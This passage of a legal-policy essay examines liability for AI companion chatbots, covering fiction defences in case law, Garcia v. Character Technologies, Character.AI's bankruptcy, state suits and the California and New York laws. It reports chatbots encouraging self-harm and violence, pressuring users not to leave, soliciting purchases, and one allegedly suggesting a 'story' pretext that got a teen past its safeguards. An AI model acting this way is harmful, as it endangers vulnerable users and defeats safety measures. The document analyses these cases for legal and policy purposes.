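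In both RuneScape cases, the conduct broke the game's rules or took place outside the game, so it is easy to apply Fairfield's rule that players are liable for what goes beyond the consent of others. The cases are much less informative about losses the rules allow. Those losses seldom reach a judge, because players who lose a fortune to a fair ambush rarely have reason to sue. A handful of cases about theft and confiscation is not enough to show that courts are ready to supervise ordinary play.

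Deception also weakens the excuse, because a person who does not know that a character is invented can't agree to a game. But the prosecutions of Drew and Melchert-Dinkel show that deception is not enough for a conviction. The state still needs a law that covers the particular wrong, and in the United States that law must protect free speech, including a good deal of cruel and false speech.

In all three cases that depended on operators' terms, the terms had less legal effect than they appeared to have. Jagex could not prevent a theft charge by denying that its gold had value, and Linden could not keep Bragg out of court by having him click to accept its terms. Lying in breach of MySpace's terms was not a federal crime. A notice that a character is fictional is useful evidence of what a user knew, but given these cases, an operator should not expect it to settle whether a loss was real or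 who is responsible for it.

### When no one is at the keyboard

Each of these defendants, whether a person or a company, was accused of a deliberate act. Theft requires dishonesty, sexual assault requires intentional touching, and the Minnesota law required intentional help. When a language model writes a companion's lines, no person chooses the words, and usually no one but the user knows about the conversation. McGlynn and Rigotti limit their argument to avatars controlled by people rather than computers. If an AI character describes a sexual act that the user did not want, there is no touching and no attacker whose intention a court could examine.

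The older cases still apply when a person uses an AI character as a tool. Someone who set up a chatbot to pose as Josh Evans and directed it at a particular girl would have made the important choices himself, even if the software wrote every message. A user who publishes a persona instructed to urge people toward self-harm comes closer to Melchert-Dinkel than an operator whose character does so unexpectedly. But Melchert-Dinkel knew the situation of the people he wrote to, while the persona's author might never learn that a particular user existed.

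The reasoning about property carries over better, but only in part. Suppose a stranger breaks into Dana's account and locks her out of the sea story she has built over a year. By the Dutch judges' reasoning, she might have lost something real, because she had put time into the story and had control of it. If he only copies her chats, she still has them, so the copying looks more like taking information than stealing property, though it would be a serious invasion of her privacy. And if the operator closes the service openly and its terms allow this, the closure would be hard to call dishonest, even if she misses the story.

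A prosecutor who wanted to treat a chatbot's encouragement like Melchert-Dinkel's would therefore have to find a person who intended it. Bereaved families who sue an operator for negligence have to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure contributed to the death, but they do not have to prove intent. They may first have to overcome the defence that the character's words were fiction.

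## When courts accept fiction as a defence, from fantasy games to chatbots

American law has no specific defence for fiction, so defendants rely on other arguments. A company sued over a game or a story argues that it could not have foreseen the harm, or that the First Amendment protects the work. A person facing criminal charges over something he wrote argues that he didn't mean it. Each of these arguments has won at least one important case, and some of those cases now help the operators of AI characters.

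### Dungeons & Dragons and violent games

In Dungeons & Dragons, players sit around a table and describe what their characters do. After a boy in Kentucky who loved the game took his own life, his mother, Sheila Watters, sued the publisher, TSR. She alleged that the game had absorbed him until he lost touch with reality, and that TSR should have warned people about the danger to mentally fragile players.

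In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), a federal appeals court ruled for TSR under Kentucky's negligence law, though the trial judge had relied on free speech. TSR could not check the state of mind of everyone who bought the game, and the only sure way to keep it from fragile players was not to sell it. As far as the judges could tell, even people who knew the boy had not foreseen his death. The judges also refused to extend strict liability to words and pictures. Under strict liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defective product, however careful it was.

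In *Watters*, the judges decided that TSR was not to blame because a publisher of rulebooks could know so little about the players. They did not have to find that the game had no effect on the boy's life. TSR never learned who was playing or what was said at the table, whereas an operator's software processes every line the user types before it answers. *Watters* therefore protects an operator less well than it protected TSR if the user wrote something alarming, but it remains a serious obstacle for the family of a user who gave no sign of distress.

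*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) gave games protection that does not depend on what the company knew. The US Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books and plays do. When California objected that players take part in the violence, Scalia answered that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been deciding how stories turn out since 1969. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, applies that passage to chatbots. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with striking down the ban but warned against assuming that new interactive games would affect people just as books do.

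*Brown* concerned a law that restricted a whole class of games because of their content. A family suing over one death asks for something narrower and has to prove a particular injury. American courts still apply free speech protections to such lawsuits, because the fear of paying damages can silence an author as effectively as a ban. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025) cites a 1979 decision that a television broadcaster had no duty to protect a boy who had allegedly become addicted to screen violence and imitated it.

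*Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025) applied the same principle to the design of a game. The plaintiffs claimed that Roblox, an online game platform, had addicted its users. A federal judge in Illinois rejected the claims, writing that free-speech protections "do not disappear simply because expression is impactful", a passage quoted by the law professor Eric Goldman in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. The plaintiffs had argued that the defendants could fix the harmful features without changing any content. According to FIRE, the judge compared this to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers, on the theory that moving a chapter heading doesn't change the book's content.

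A companion that answers a user's good night by saying it has one more thing to tell her is also using a cliffhanger, and a court that followed *Angelilli* might well protect it. But unlike a novelist's cliffhanger, the companion's is a reply to a particular person who has just said she needs to sleep.

### Fantasies about crimes

The outcome of *United States v. Valle* (2015) depended on what Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, had intended. He had used a fetish website to discuss kidnapping, killing and eating women he knew, including his wife. She found the messages and went to the authorities, and a jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap. The trial judge overturned the verdict, and an appeals court agreed, two votes to one.

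Valle wrote on his profile on the site that "no matter what I say, it is all fantasy", but the appeals court did not simply take his word for it. Prosecutors accepted that his exchanges with 21 of 24 people were fantasy, and the judges could not find a reliable difference between those and the other three. In the supposedly real chats, dates for a kidnapping passed without anyone acting or mentioning it. Valle also claimed to have equipment he did not own, and he never met his alleged co-conspirators. The judges used much the same test that philosophers use to tell imagining from believing, which is whether the person relies on the idea when it is time to act.

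Valle's wife had never joined the fantasy and was presumably terrified to find her name in it. The fictional frame did not contain that harm. But prosecutors charged Valle with conspiracy, which requires a real agreement to commit a crime, not a pretended one.

In the English case *R v Chail* (2023), the user did act. On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion called Sarai. When he told the chatbot that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and when he said his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this wise.

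Chail pleaded guilty to charges that included an offence under the Treason Act 1842. The judge concluded that he had become psychotic and imposed a nine-year custodial sentence, to begin in a psychiatric hospital because of his illness. The encouraging replies from his Replika companion did not shift responsibility for the crime to anyone else, and nobody at Replika's operator stood trial with him. A human friend who had sent the same replies, knowing that he was serious, might have been charged with encouraging the crime, but Replika's software had no intention that a prosecutor could prove.

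The case also shows a risk in Valle's defence, because messages from a user planning an attack and a user writing a thriller can look identical until one of them buys a weapon. If Chail had stayed at home, his messages to Sarai might have been as hard to prosecute as Valle's.

### A radio contest

In the summer of 1970, the Los Angeles radio station KHJ sent a disc jockey around the area in a red car. The station announced where he was going, and the first listener to find him and meet some condition won a small cash prize. Two teenagers in separate cars arrived too late at one stop and followed him toward the next at up to 80 miles an hour. One of them forced Ronald Weirum's car onto the center divider, where it overturned, killing him.

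In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against the station's owner. The judges thought it foreseeable that teenagers would race to the prize. They also quickly rejected the free-speech defence, because the First Amendment does not permit "the infliction of physical injury merely because achieved by word, rather than act".

RKO's contest was far more innocent in content than Dungeons & Dragons or the games in *Brown*, since nobody in it pretended to kill anyone. But to play it well, a listener had to cross a real city before everyone else, whereas a Dungeons & Dragons player only has to tell a good story. The station also kept up the excitement while its listeners were driving, and it could have changed the rules or ended the contest at any moment. Weirum was not playing, so he had not agreed to whatever listeners may have consented to by joining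 the chase.

Later courts kept the exception narrow. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who had died sued the singer Ozzy Osbourne and his record company over a song about suicide. A California appeals court found the case different from *Weirum*, partly because the song did not urge listeners in real time to do anything. The court also noted that Osbourne had recorded the song years before the young man's death.

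An AI character resembles both the disc jockey and the song. Like a song, it mostly deals in feelings and imagined events, and Dana isn't meant to leave her chair when the ship's cook asks her to fetch a rope. But like the disc jockey, it speaks live, and it also adjusts to what one user has just told it. It can ask for things outside the story too, such as $10 or another hour of chat before bed. The more it calls for real acts from a user whose messages show she is in trouble, the more the case resembles *Weirum*. The operator can still point out that no employee wrote the words. A court would then have to ask whether the company should have foreseen roughly what its chatbot might say.

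### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. According to the lawsuit his mother, Megan Garcia, filed that October, he had fallen in love with a chatbot modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from Game of Thrones. In their last exchange, he asked whether he could come home right then, and the chatbot urged him to.

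In a love story, asking someone to come home is ordinary, but Garcia's complaint treats the exchange as one between a suicidal boy and a product that encouraged him. Dana's line about not being there in the morning is ambiguous in the same way. The complaint also alleges addiction and sexual conversations with a child.

Garcia sued Character.AI's operator, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case, citing the lawsuits over Dungeons & Dragons and Osbourne's song and arguing that "the medium makes no difference", according to Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025).

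On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. At that stage an American judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. The order therefore did not find that the app had contributed to Setzer's death.

Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, as Middle Tennessee State University's Free Speech Center explains. But she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The company had compared its characters to video games and other protected media, but in her view it had not explained how they were similar. She found some support in Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media. Barrett wondered whether a company that lets an AI tool decide what to remove is still expressing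 a human judgment.

Garcia's lawyer told Courthouse News that this was the first time a court had ruled that AI chat is not speech. That overstates the order, which left the question open until the judge had seen evidence.

The other important passage concerned product liability, the law on injuries from defective goods. Conway accepted that courts do not generally treat ideas, words or images as products. She therefore treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Her examples of possible defects included the lack of an age check and of a way to report problems. A complaint that Daenerys was too seductive a character would presumably concern expression and so fall outside product liability.

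Conway also allowed a negligence claim, reasoning that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. TSR won in 1990 because it could neither foresee nor control the risk in its case. Google also remained a defendant in the case before Conway, partly because it had allegedly helped build the underlying model into the app.

The judge dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. That claim requires outrageous conduct, which the judge said Garcia had not properly alleged. Goldman adds a second reason, that any such conduct was aimed at the boy, not his mother. The dismissal fits awkwardly with the rest of the order, and Goldman wishes the judge had explained it. But a company's conduct can be careless without being outrageous, as it is in most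 negligence cases.

One surviving claim dealt directly with the fictional frame. Garcia said the company had deceived consumers by offering some characters that insisted they were real people and others that appeared as psychologists or therapists. Goldman answers that such lines are part of the content and that a character who claims a therapist's qualifications sounds more like gameplay than the marketing of a licensed service. This answer is good if the user is playing at therapy, but weaker if he chose the character because he wants help. Both users see the same "therapist" label, so a court would have to look at how the service presented the character, what else appeared on the screen and what the user wrote.

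### Speech, defects and the critics

FIRE asked Conway to let the company appeal immediately. It argues that arranging words into intelligible messages is about as clear an example of speech as there could be, no matter whose speech it is. A language model's developers choose its training material and reward some answers over others, and its users steer it with what they type. FIRE compares Setzer's conversations to interactive fan fiction, or to talking with an actor dressed as a Game of Thrones character, and expects the court would have protected either.

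FIRE also argues that if a model's output were not speech, a government could forbid AI systems to criticize it or make them leave the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of World War II, out of a student's history project. People would be unable to sue for defamation over a chatbot's falsehoods, because defamation requires a statement. AEI adds that Barrett was writing about a company's right to make editorial decisions, while Conway was considering users' right to receive what a chatbot writes.

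Goldman also disputes the distinction between defects and ideas. He thinks an app's design is part of what its developer expresses, and that nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app does. He adds that courts may lack the power to order the defects fixed, since the Constitution prevented the government from requiring age checks online.

The critics are probably right that the output is speech. It communicates ideas to people who want to read them, and a constitutional rule that stopped protecting a novel once a machine had helped to write it would be hard to apply. The best reply is that this does not decide the case. FIRE's own example of defamation supports that reply, because a person who defames someone is speaking and still has to pay damages. The same was true of RKO. The nurse in Minnesota who posed online as an invented suicidal woman also used only words, and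 his conviction for assisting a suicide survived a free-speech challenge to the rest of the law.

FIRE would reply that these exceptions are narrow, and that courts have refused for decades to add a general one for words that have a bad effect on somebody. It is right about the refusals, but most of them involved a publisher or broadcaster who addressed everyone at once and could not know how one member of the audience was taking it. A judge in those cases worried that a company would have to make all its work bland enough for its most fragile customer. An operator's software can interrupt a story for a user who says she wants to die and still write a bleak one for somebody else, so a duty to respond to her need not make every story bland.

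As for the line between defects and ideas, Goldman has shown that it is blurred, but not that it is imaginary. One way to test a complaint is to ask whether the company could fix the problem while every character went on saying exactly what it said before. Applied to some of the complaints a user or parent might make, the test gives these results:

| Complaint | Could the characters' lines stay the same? |
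|---|---|
| The app did not check the age of a 14-year-old | Yes, for everyone allowed to use it |
| There was no way to report a character | Yes |
| The company did not warn parents | Yes |
| The character kept playing after a sincere plea for help | No, but only the reply to that plea would have to change |
| The character begged the user not to log off | No |
| The love story was too absorbing | No |

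The first three are fairly ordinary product complaints. The last is about the story itself and should fail under *Brown* and *Angelilli*. The two in between are the hardest and probably the most important, since tests of companion apps have found characters that keep role-playing when a user is in crisis or make it hard for the user to leave.

Goldman has an answer even to the first three. If a missing age check did any damage, it did so by letting a child reach the words, so the harm still came from speech. That is true, but a bar that serves a 14-year-old is at fault for not checking the customer's age, even though the drink does the damage. The analogy has limits, because alcohol has no constitutional protection and *Brown* struck down a rule that kept children from violent games. But in June 2025, soon after Conway's order, the Supreme Court in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* upheld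 a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify that their visitors are adults. That decision covers sexual material and not companionship, so it applies to only some of what happens on a role-play system.

A plaintiff who overcomes these obstacles still has to prove causation. *Watters* failed partly because the judges could not tell why the boy had died. A complete record of the conversations would give a jury in a chatbot case much more evidence, though it could not show what would have happened without them.

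### A settlement and a bankruptcy

Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026, before a jury heard it. The court dismissed the suit but gave the parties 90 days to finish the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the companies had also agreed in principle to settle with several other families. The settlement left the question of fault undecided, and Character.AI never got to make the fuller free-speech argument, backed by evidence, that Conway had seemed to invite.

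Her order is therefore a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. Other judges may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it, just as she did not have to follow the Illinois judge in *Angelilli*.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. In a court filing, it blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The accounts suggest that computing costs are a simpler explanation than the lawsuits, so the bankruptcy does not prove that such suits can destroy a company. Bot Mutiny, relying on 404 Media's report of the chief executive's declaration, says the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January through August 2026, or about $7 million a month. Its revenue from all sources had never exceeded $5.3 million a month,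 so it would have been losing money even if nobody had sued it.

According to the same declaration, the company added advertising to the app in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. An operator that earns money this way has a strong reason to put a price next to a character's plea, as Dana's operator did, though the declaration does not say what users could buy.

On December 2, 2026, Character.ai named the winners of a court-supervised auction. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the platform, including the brand, apps and AI models. Disney bid $20 million for a license to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds. The platform would keep running, and adults would keep their characters and chat histories, but the buyer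 would not receive the accounts of users under 18. The court still has to approve both sales, with a hearing set for December 7 and 8.

For people who say the platform harmed them, the terms of the sale matter more than the price. The company is selling its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" as far as the law allows, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In general, the buyer in such a sale gets the business without its old debts, and people with claims against the seller share the money the sale raises. A family with a strong case could win and still collect little from the company. Conway's decision to keep Google in Garcia's case may therefore matter a good deal to later plaintiffs, because Google can pay.

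The bankruptcy filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed do not show how the court will treat the pending lawsuits. Filing for bankruptcy normally halts private suits against a company. Governments can usually keep enforcing consumer and safety laws, although they cannot simply collect the money they win.

### The states' cases and the verdicts so far

Kentucky sued Character Technologies on January 8, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the suit the first of its kind by a state. In the complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General argues that the company's ban on open-ended chat for minors left other harmful features in place, including Stories, in which a minor sets up scenes between characters.

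Parts of the complaint were secret until October, when the state disclosed allegations that characters had sometimes advised users to starve, injure or kill themselves, according to Jeff Horwitz's Reuters report *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (2026). The conversations took place in 2025, after Garcia had sued. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) notes that their circumstances are unclear and that the complaint does not give the users' ages, though it describes some as children. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour and could not, but one person's test of a later version is weak evidence of what the app did in 2025.

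The complaint's most significant new allegation may be that in March 2025 a user emailed the company's help center to report a character that had mocked the user as a mentally ill kid and urged them to kill themselves. If the email is genuine, the company had been told about the kind of harm that TSR could say nobody had predicted. That would make it hard for the company to argue that the danger was unimaginable, though it would not prove that the company could foresee what a different character would say to a different user.

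These allegations are also harder to excuse as fiction than Setzer's love story was. A user might want a cruel character, and a fictional bully's insults can be part of the entertainment. But a user who complains to the help center has stepped outside the fiction to tell the operator in earnest that it has gone too far, whatever they agreed to when the scene began.

A state that sues under consumer-protection law can often win by showing that a company misled the public or treated it unfairly, without having to prove what caused a particular death, as a bereaved family must. Such a victory would leave the question of causation unresolved. The investigation that several other states began after Garcia's suit found only potential violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

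OpenAI faces suits from states and families over ChatGPT, a general assistant, and one of the suits involves a fictional pretext. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, allege that when he asked about suicide, ChatGPT indicated that it could say more if the question was for a story. He then allegedly used that pretext to get around its safeguards. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued that he broke its terms of use, which forbid users to bypass safety measures.

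If the parents' account is right, the fictional frame did the opposite of what a defendant in *Brown* or *Valle* would claim for it. Neither side was making up a story, and the word "story" served only to get an answer that the chatbot would otherwise have withheld. OpenAI can argue that a user who lies about his purpose shares the blame. That argument is much weaker if the software suggested the lie, and weaker still if the user was a child in obvious distress.

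As of late October 2026, no court was reported to have held a chatbot company liable for a user's death or injury, and no appeals court had decided whether a character's lines are speech. The best-known case ended in a settlement, so the lack of liability rulings does not mean the companies have been winning in court.

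## Which limits on companion and role-play systems the evidence justifies

California and New York passed laws on how AI companions may behave while courts were still deciding whether a character's words count as speech. Researchers also proposed further limits. Some proposals restrict operator practices, such as making it hard for users to leave. Others restrict the story itself, which takes more away from people who use characters without trouble.

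In the table, a "well supported" limit places little burden on other users. In addition, either cases or studies show the problem it addresses, or it follows directly from what players can agree to. A limit is "weakly supported" if the reasoning for it is plausible but untested, or if the evidence conflicts. These ratings are judgments, and a reader who worries more about rare deaths than about spoiled stories could reasonably raise some of them. The middle column shows which condition of a working fictional frame each limit serves.

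| Limit | Condition it serves | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A stop signal that always works | The player can stop | Well supported |
| No pressure at goodbye | The player can stop and return to ordinary life | Well supported |
| Stepping out of character on signs of real danger | Somebody watches for distress | Well supported |
| No claims to be human or a licensed therapist, when the user is in earnest | The player knows it is play | Well supported |
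| Repeated AI reminders | The player knows it is play | Weakly supported |
| No purchases solicited by a character | The player agreed to the scope | Weakly supported for adults |
| Notice before a companion changes or disappears | The player returns to ordinary life | Weakly supported |
| No sexual role-play for minors | The player is able to consent | Well supported |
| No romantic role-play for minors | The player is able to consent | Weakly supported |
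| No dark themes for adults | None | Unsupported |

### Stopping and leaving

In an app, a stop button outside the text box can work better than the safe word live role-players use, because the software doesn't have to interpret whether Dana or her sailor is speaking. When she presses it, the system stops playing the cook and asks whether she wants to end the story, change it or leave it until tomorrow. If she comes back the next evening, the cook should not act hurt that she stopped.

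The best objection to the button is that some users may never press it because they feel loyal to a companion, much as some of Montola's players kept going for each other's sake. That is a good reason to have other protections as well, but the button doesn't burden people who don't need it. The case for it rests more on consent than on trial evidence, because agreeing to a story means little if a person can't withdraw.

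The rule against pressure at goodbye has better experimental evidence. De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative replies delay people who have decided to leave, and that one app managed without them. The measured harm is small, and a defender of free expression can say that a clingy pirate is a legitimate character. The rule should therefore apply when the user leaves the app, not when her character leaves a scene in the story. The software will sometimes confuse the two, but the mistake does little harm, since at worst a character's goodbye is too polite for the role. An adult who wants a possessive character could choose one in the settings beforehand, and so consent to the pleading.

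### Signs of real danger

Strong evidence supports the duty to step out of character. The companion apps in the Singapore test rarely referred suicidal users to crisis help. Better detection alone would not be enough, because Grok usually recognized the risk and still responded badly.

Operators can object that classifiers make many mistakes and that monitoring conversations invades privacy, and both points affect how the duty should work. An operator can reasonably promise to respond well to the signs its software detects, but not to detect every sign. The response can start with a question about whether the sailor or Dana is speaking, and become firmer if the signs are clear.

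### What a character may claim to be

Almost every character in fiction is human, so a ban on claiming to be human would rule out most role-play. The cook can say that he is human and that he is freezing. The evidence supports a narrower limit, that the system should say it is software when a user sincerely asks whether she is talking to a person. If it lies to her about this, she cannot agree to take part in a fiction, just as the victims of Lori Drew and William Melchert-Dinkel could not.

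The software can't always distinguish a sincere question from a scripted one. But a truthful one-sentence answer in brackets interrupts the story for only a few seconds, so an operator can provide one whenever there is doubt.

A character presented as a therapist raises the same problem with higher stakes. Character.AI's "Therapist" had the worst result in the Singapore test, but other characters did almost as badly. The title therefore probably didn't cause the bad replies, though it does attract people who need good ones. Goldman objects that a character's credentials are part of the gameplay, but this objection is much weaker if the operator lists the character where people look for help, or if the character tells a distressed user that it holds a license.

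Repeated reminders that a companion isn't human are a poorer way to keep users aware of that, since most users already know it and the reminders may hurt lonely users. The best evidence for reminders comes from Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which a warm AI made people somewhat more inclined to think AI is conscious. But the reminders don't address that belief, because a user can agree that her companion isn't human and still think it has feelings.

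### Purchases and endings

When the cook begged Dana for a coat, he went beyond what she had agreed to. None of the companion experiments described so far had a character ask for money, so we don't know how many users would pay and regret it. The argument for limiting such requests relies on Balkin's point that an operator who brings commerce into a world has a weaker claim to protection for that world, and on evidence that people respond to characters they know are unreal.

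One objection is that adults happily buy costumes for game characters and give coins to street performers who beg in character. An operator could meet the concern by moving the coat to a shop page with a price. The cook could thank Dana if she bought it, but would no longer plead with her to. The case for a limit is stronger for a child, who may not be able to agree to the sale at all.

The argument for warning users before a companion changes comes from the Replika users who grieved over the sudden change in 2023. Nobody has compared them with users who had a warning, so it is unclear how much grief a warning would prevent. The best objection is that some changes can't wait. If a companion is encouraging self-harm, the operator should stop it immediately and explain the change afterward.

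A company that closes because it has run out of money may also be unable to afford to keep its characters running through a 30-day notice period. Letting users read and download their old chats would cost far less.

### Minors, romance and sex

A ban on sexual role-play with minors is justified without a trial, which nobody has run or ethically could. An adult who has sexual conversations with a 14-year-old can't excuse them as role-play, because a child can't consent to them. The same reasoning applies to a company whose software does this.

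The serious objection to age checks is that they would burden many adults. An operator could reduce that burden by checking only the people who want sexual content and leaving other role-play, such as detective and fantasy stories, open to everyone.

Romance is harder to judge. Teenagers have always read and written love stories, and some users have learned about themselves by trying out a role. The long-term studies of companions followed adults, and most of the evidence about overreliance in teenagers comes from Reddit posts. The support for banning every romantic scene is therefore weak. There is a stronger argument against a companion that tells a child every night that it loves her, because the love is directed at the child herself and the story has no ending.

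Some proposals would go further and bar minors entirely. In 2025, California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have prohibited offering companion systems to children if the software could foreseeably harm them in specified ways, such as by encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, fearing that such broad restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" (Newsday, 2025). His concern was reasonable, because an operator can rarely guarantee what a language model will say.

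### Dark stories for adults

Adults in Montola's study chose to play out a rape and mostly valued the experience. The Supreme Court protected violent games in *Brown* even for minors. Judging by the "Best Friend" in the Singapore test, a ban on cruel characters would also leave most of the danger in place.

The best argument for banning despair from role-play is that a character's despair may also be the user's own, and software can't reliably tell when it is. But a ban would also remove a place where users might mention their despair, and could send them to a tool that nobody monitors. Responding when a user is in real danger addresses the problem more directly. Other reasons still justify restricting sexual scenes with child characters and scenes that use real people who never joined the role-play.

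### The recommendations of Voinea and colleagues

Voinea and colleagues propose practical measures based on their argument about companies' responsibility. When designing a chatbot, they say, companies should include cues that bring users out of the fiction at important moments, tools that show how long and how often a person has been chatting, and time limits for minors and vulnerable users. During development, companies should attack their own systems to find failures, use software that flags suicidal language, and consult professionals and future users if the chatbot is meant for a sensitive use such as mental health support. After release, they should monitor conversations, look for trends such as compulsive use, fix the problems they find, bring in outside auditors, and let users see their own chat histories.

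Much of this fits the evidence. Showing adults how many hours they have spent helps them decide and leaves the choice to them. Repeated testing makes sense because many failures appear only after several exchanges. The recommendation about cues is more doubtful, although tying them to particular moments is better than running them on a timer.

Voinea and colleagues' table of measures also includes "Remove anthropomorphic traits like first-person language", while their discussion asks companies only to moderate such traits. The difference matters because a character such as a ship's cook is hard to play without saying "I". The table doesn't include a stop button or any rule about purchases or notice, though Voinea and colleagues say that it isn't exhaustive.

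They also say that if a chatbot keeps producing grave harms despite serious efforts to prevent them, the company may have to delay release, restrict the product to controlled settings or withdraw it. They would weigh the remaining risk against the benefits and the safer alternatives. Companion apps seem to have a safer alternative, since some newer models can play a companion and mostly behave well. An operator whose app still fails badly should therefore try changing the model before withdrawing a companion that people depend on.

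### What California and New York require

California has two laws on companion systems. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is already in effect. Most of SB 1119, a children's law also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, takes effect in July 2027, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the signed text. New York's companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect in November 2025. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, adds rules for minors.

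| Law | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, in force | Disclose that the companion is AI if a reasonable person could be misled. Keep a suicide protocol. Remind known minors every three hours. | Injured users can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Adam's Law, child rules from July 1, 2027 | Take reasonable measures against simulated romantic interest in a child, claims to be human or sentient, and discouraging breaks. Limit sessions by default to one hour, and use to two hours a day. | Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Harmed children can sue. |
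| Article 47, in force | Keep a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Tell every user at the start, and every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. | The attorney general can seek penalties |
| S9051-B, from January 1, 2027 | Keep twelve "unsafe" features away from minors. Check users' ages. | The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, damages and the destruction of data |

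For adults, both states rely mainly on disclosure and a suicide protocol. Under the wording in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702* (2026), someone who chats for two hours and fifty minutes every evening sees only the opening notice. New York's Article 47 also requires reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts (Counsel Stack, *New York § 1701*, 2026). According to WSHU (2025), the operator must refer users at risk to a crisis center, and the fines help pay for suicide prevention. SB 243 also requires a referral, but its text doesn't require the character to stop the role-play, so an operator might comply by showing a banner while the scene continues.

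None of the four laws guarantees adults a stop button, a way to say goodbye without pressure to stay, protection from characters that beg, or notice before a companion disappears. Lawmakers have chosen reminders, which have only weak evidence behind them, and left out two of the better-supported limits.

SB 243 also exempts video game characters that can reply only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. An operator therefore can't qualify just by calling its product fiction, because the software must be unable to discuss anything outside the game.

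Adam's Law comes closest to the limits that the evidence supports, though only for children. It covers characters that discourage breaks, tell a child she needs to come back often, or ask for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". The cook's request for a coat may qualify, since he says he will die without it. But a child can sue over lost money only if she has lost more than $1,000, which would mean buying 101 coats. For smaller losses, she would have to rely on a prosecutor.

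The rule about romance covers interest in the child, so two characters in her story could presumably fall in love with each other. The rule is less clear about whether one of them could fall in love with the character she plays.

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm. Under the law's text, however, an operator facing a credible and imminent threat must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It should not notify a parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm. This is sensible, because a child's home can be part of the danger.

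Adam's Law seems to leave a six-month gap in protections for minors that its supporters may not have intended. It repeals SB 243's special duties to known minors without setting a date for the repeal, and California laws normally take effect on January 1. Its new rules for children don't start until July 1. For the first six months of 2027, the text of the two laws seems to give operators no duty to send known minors reminders or to keep explicit images from them, although other laws may still apply.

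The law's other weakness is that until 2032 it exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits. Even in its best month, Character.AI was earning at a rate of only about $64 million a year, so a company of its size would escape an audit that a large maker of general models has to undergo. Yet the companion apps did far worse than most of the general models in the Singapore test.

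New York's new law is stricter and much less careful about fiction. It forbids output suggesting that the companion is "a real or fictional individual or character that is human, alive" or has human emotions. Read literally, this stops a 15-year-old from questioning a human suspect in a detective story. The law also forbids flattery, personal opinions and any suggestion of a personal relationship.

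Two other clauses could make a companion less safe. One forbids unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what she wrote. The system could probably still ask about an alarming message, but perhaps not check in with her the next day. The other forbids using personal information or details about her health from an earlier session. A companion that learned on Monday that she had thought about suicide would seemingly have to ignore this on Tuesday. California avoids this problem by exempting information needed for the child's safety from its limits on memory.

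New York's law handles terms of service well. It voids any contract term that would waive an operator's liability under the law, so a company that breaks the rules can't escape liability because a user clicked "accept." The law also requires a choice of age checks, at least one of which must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator.

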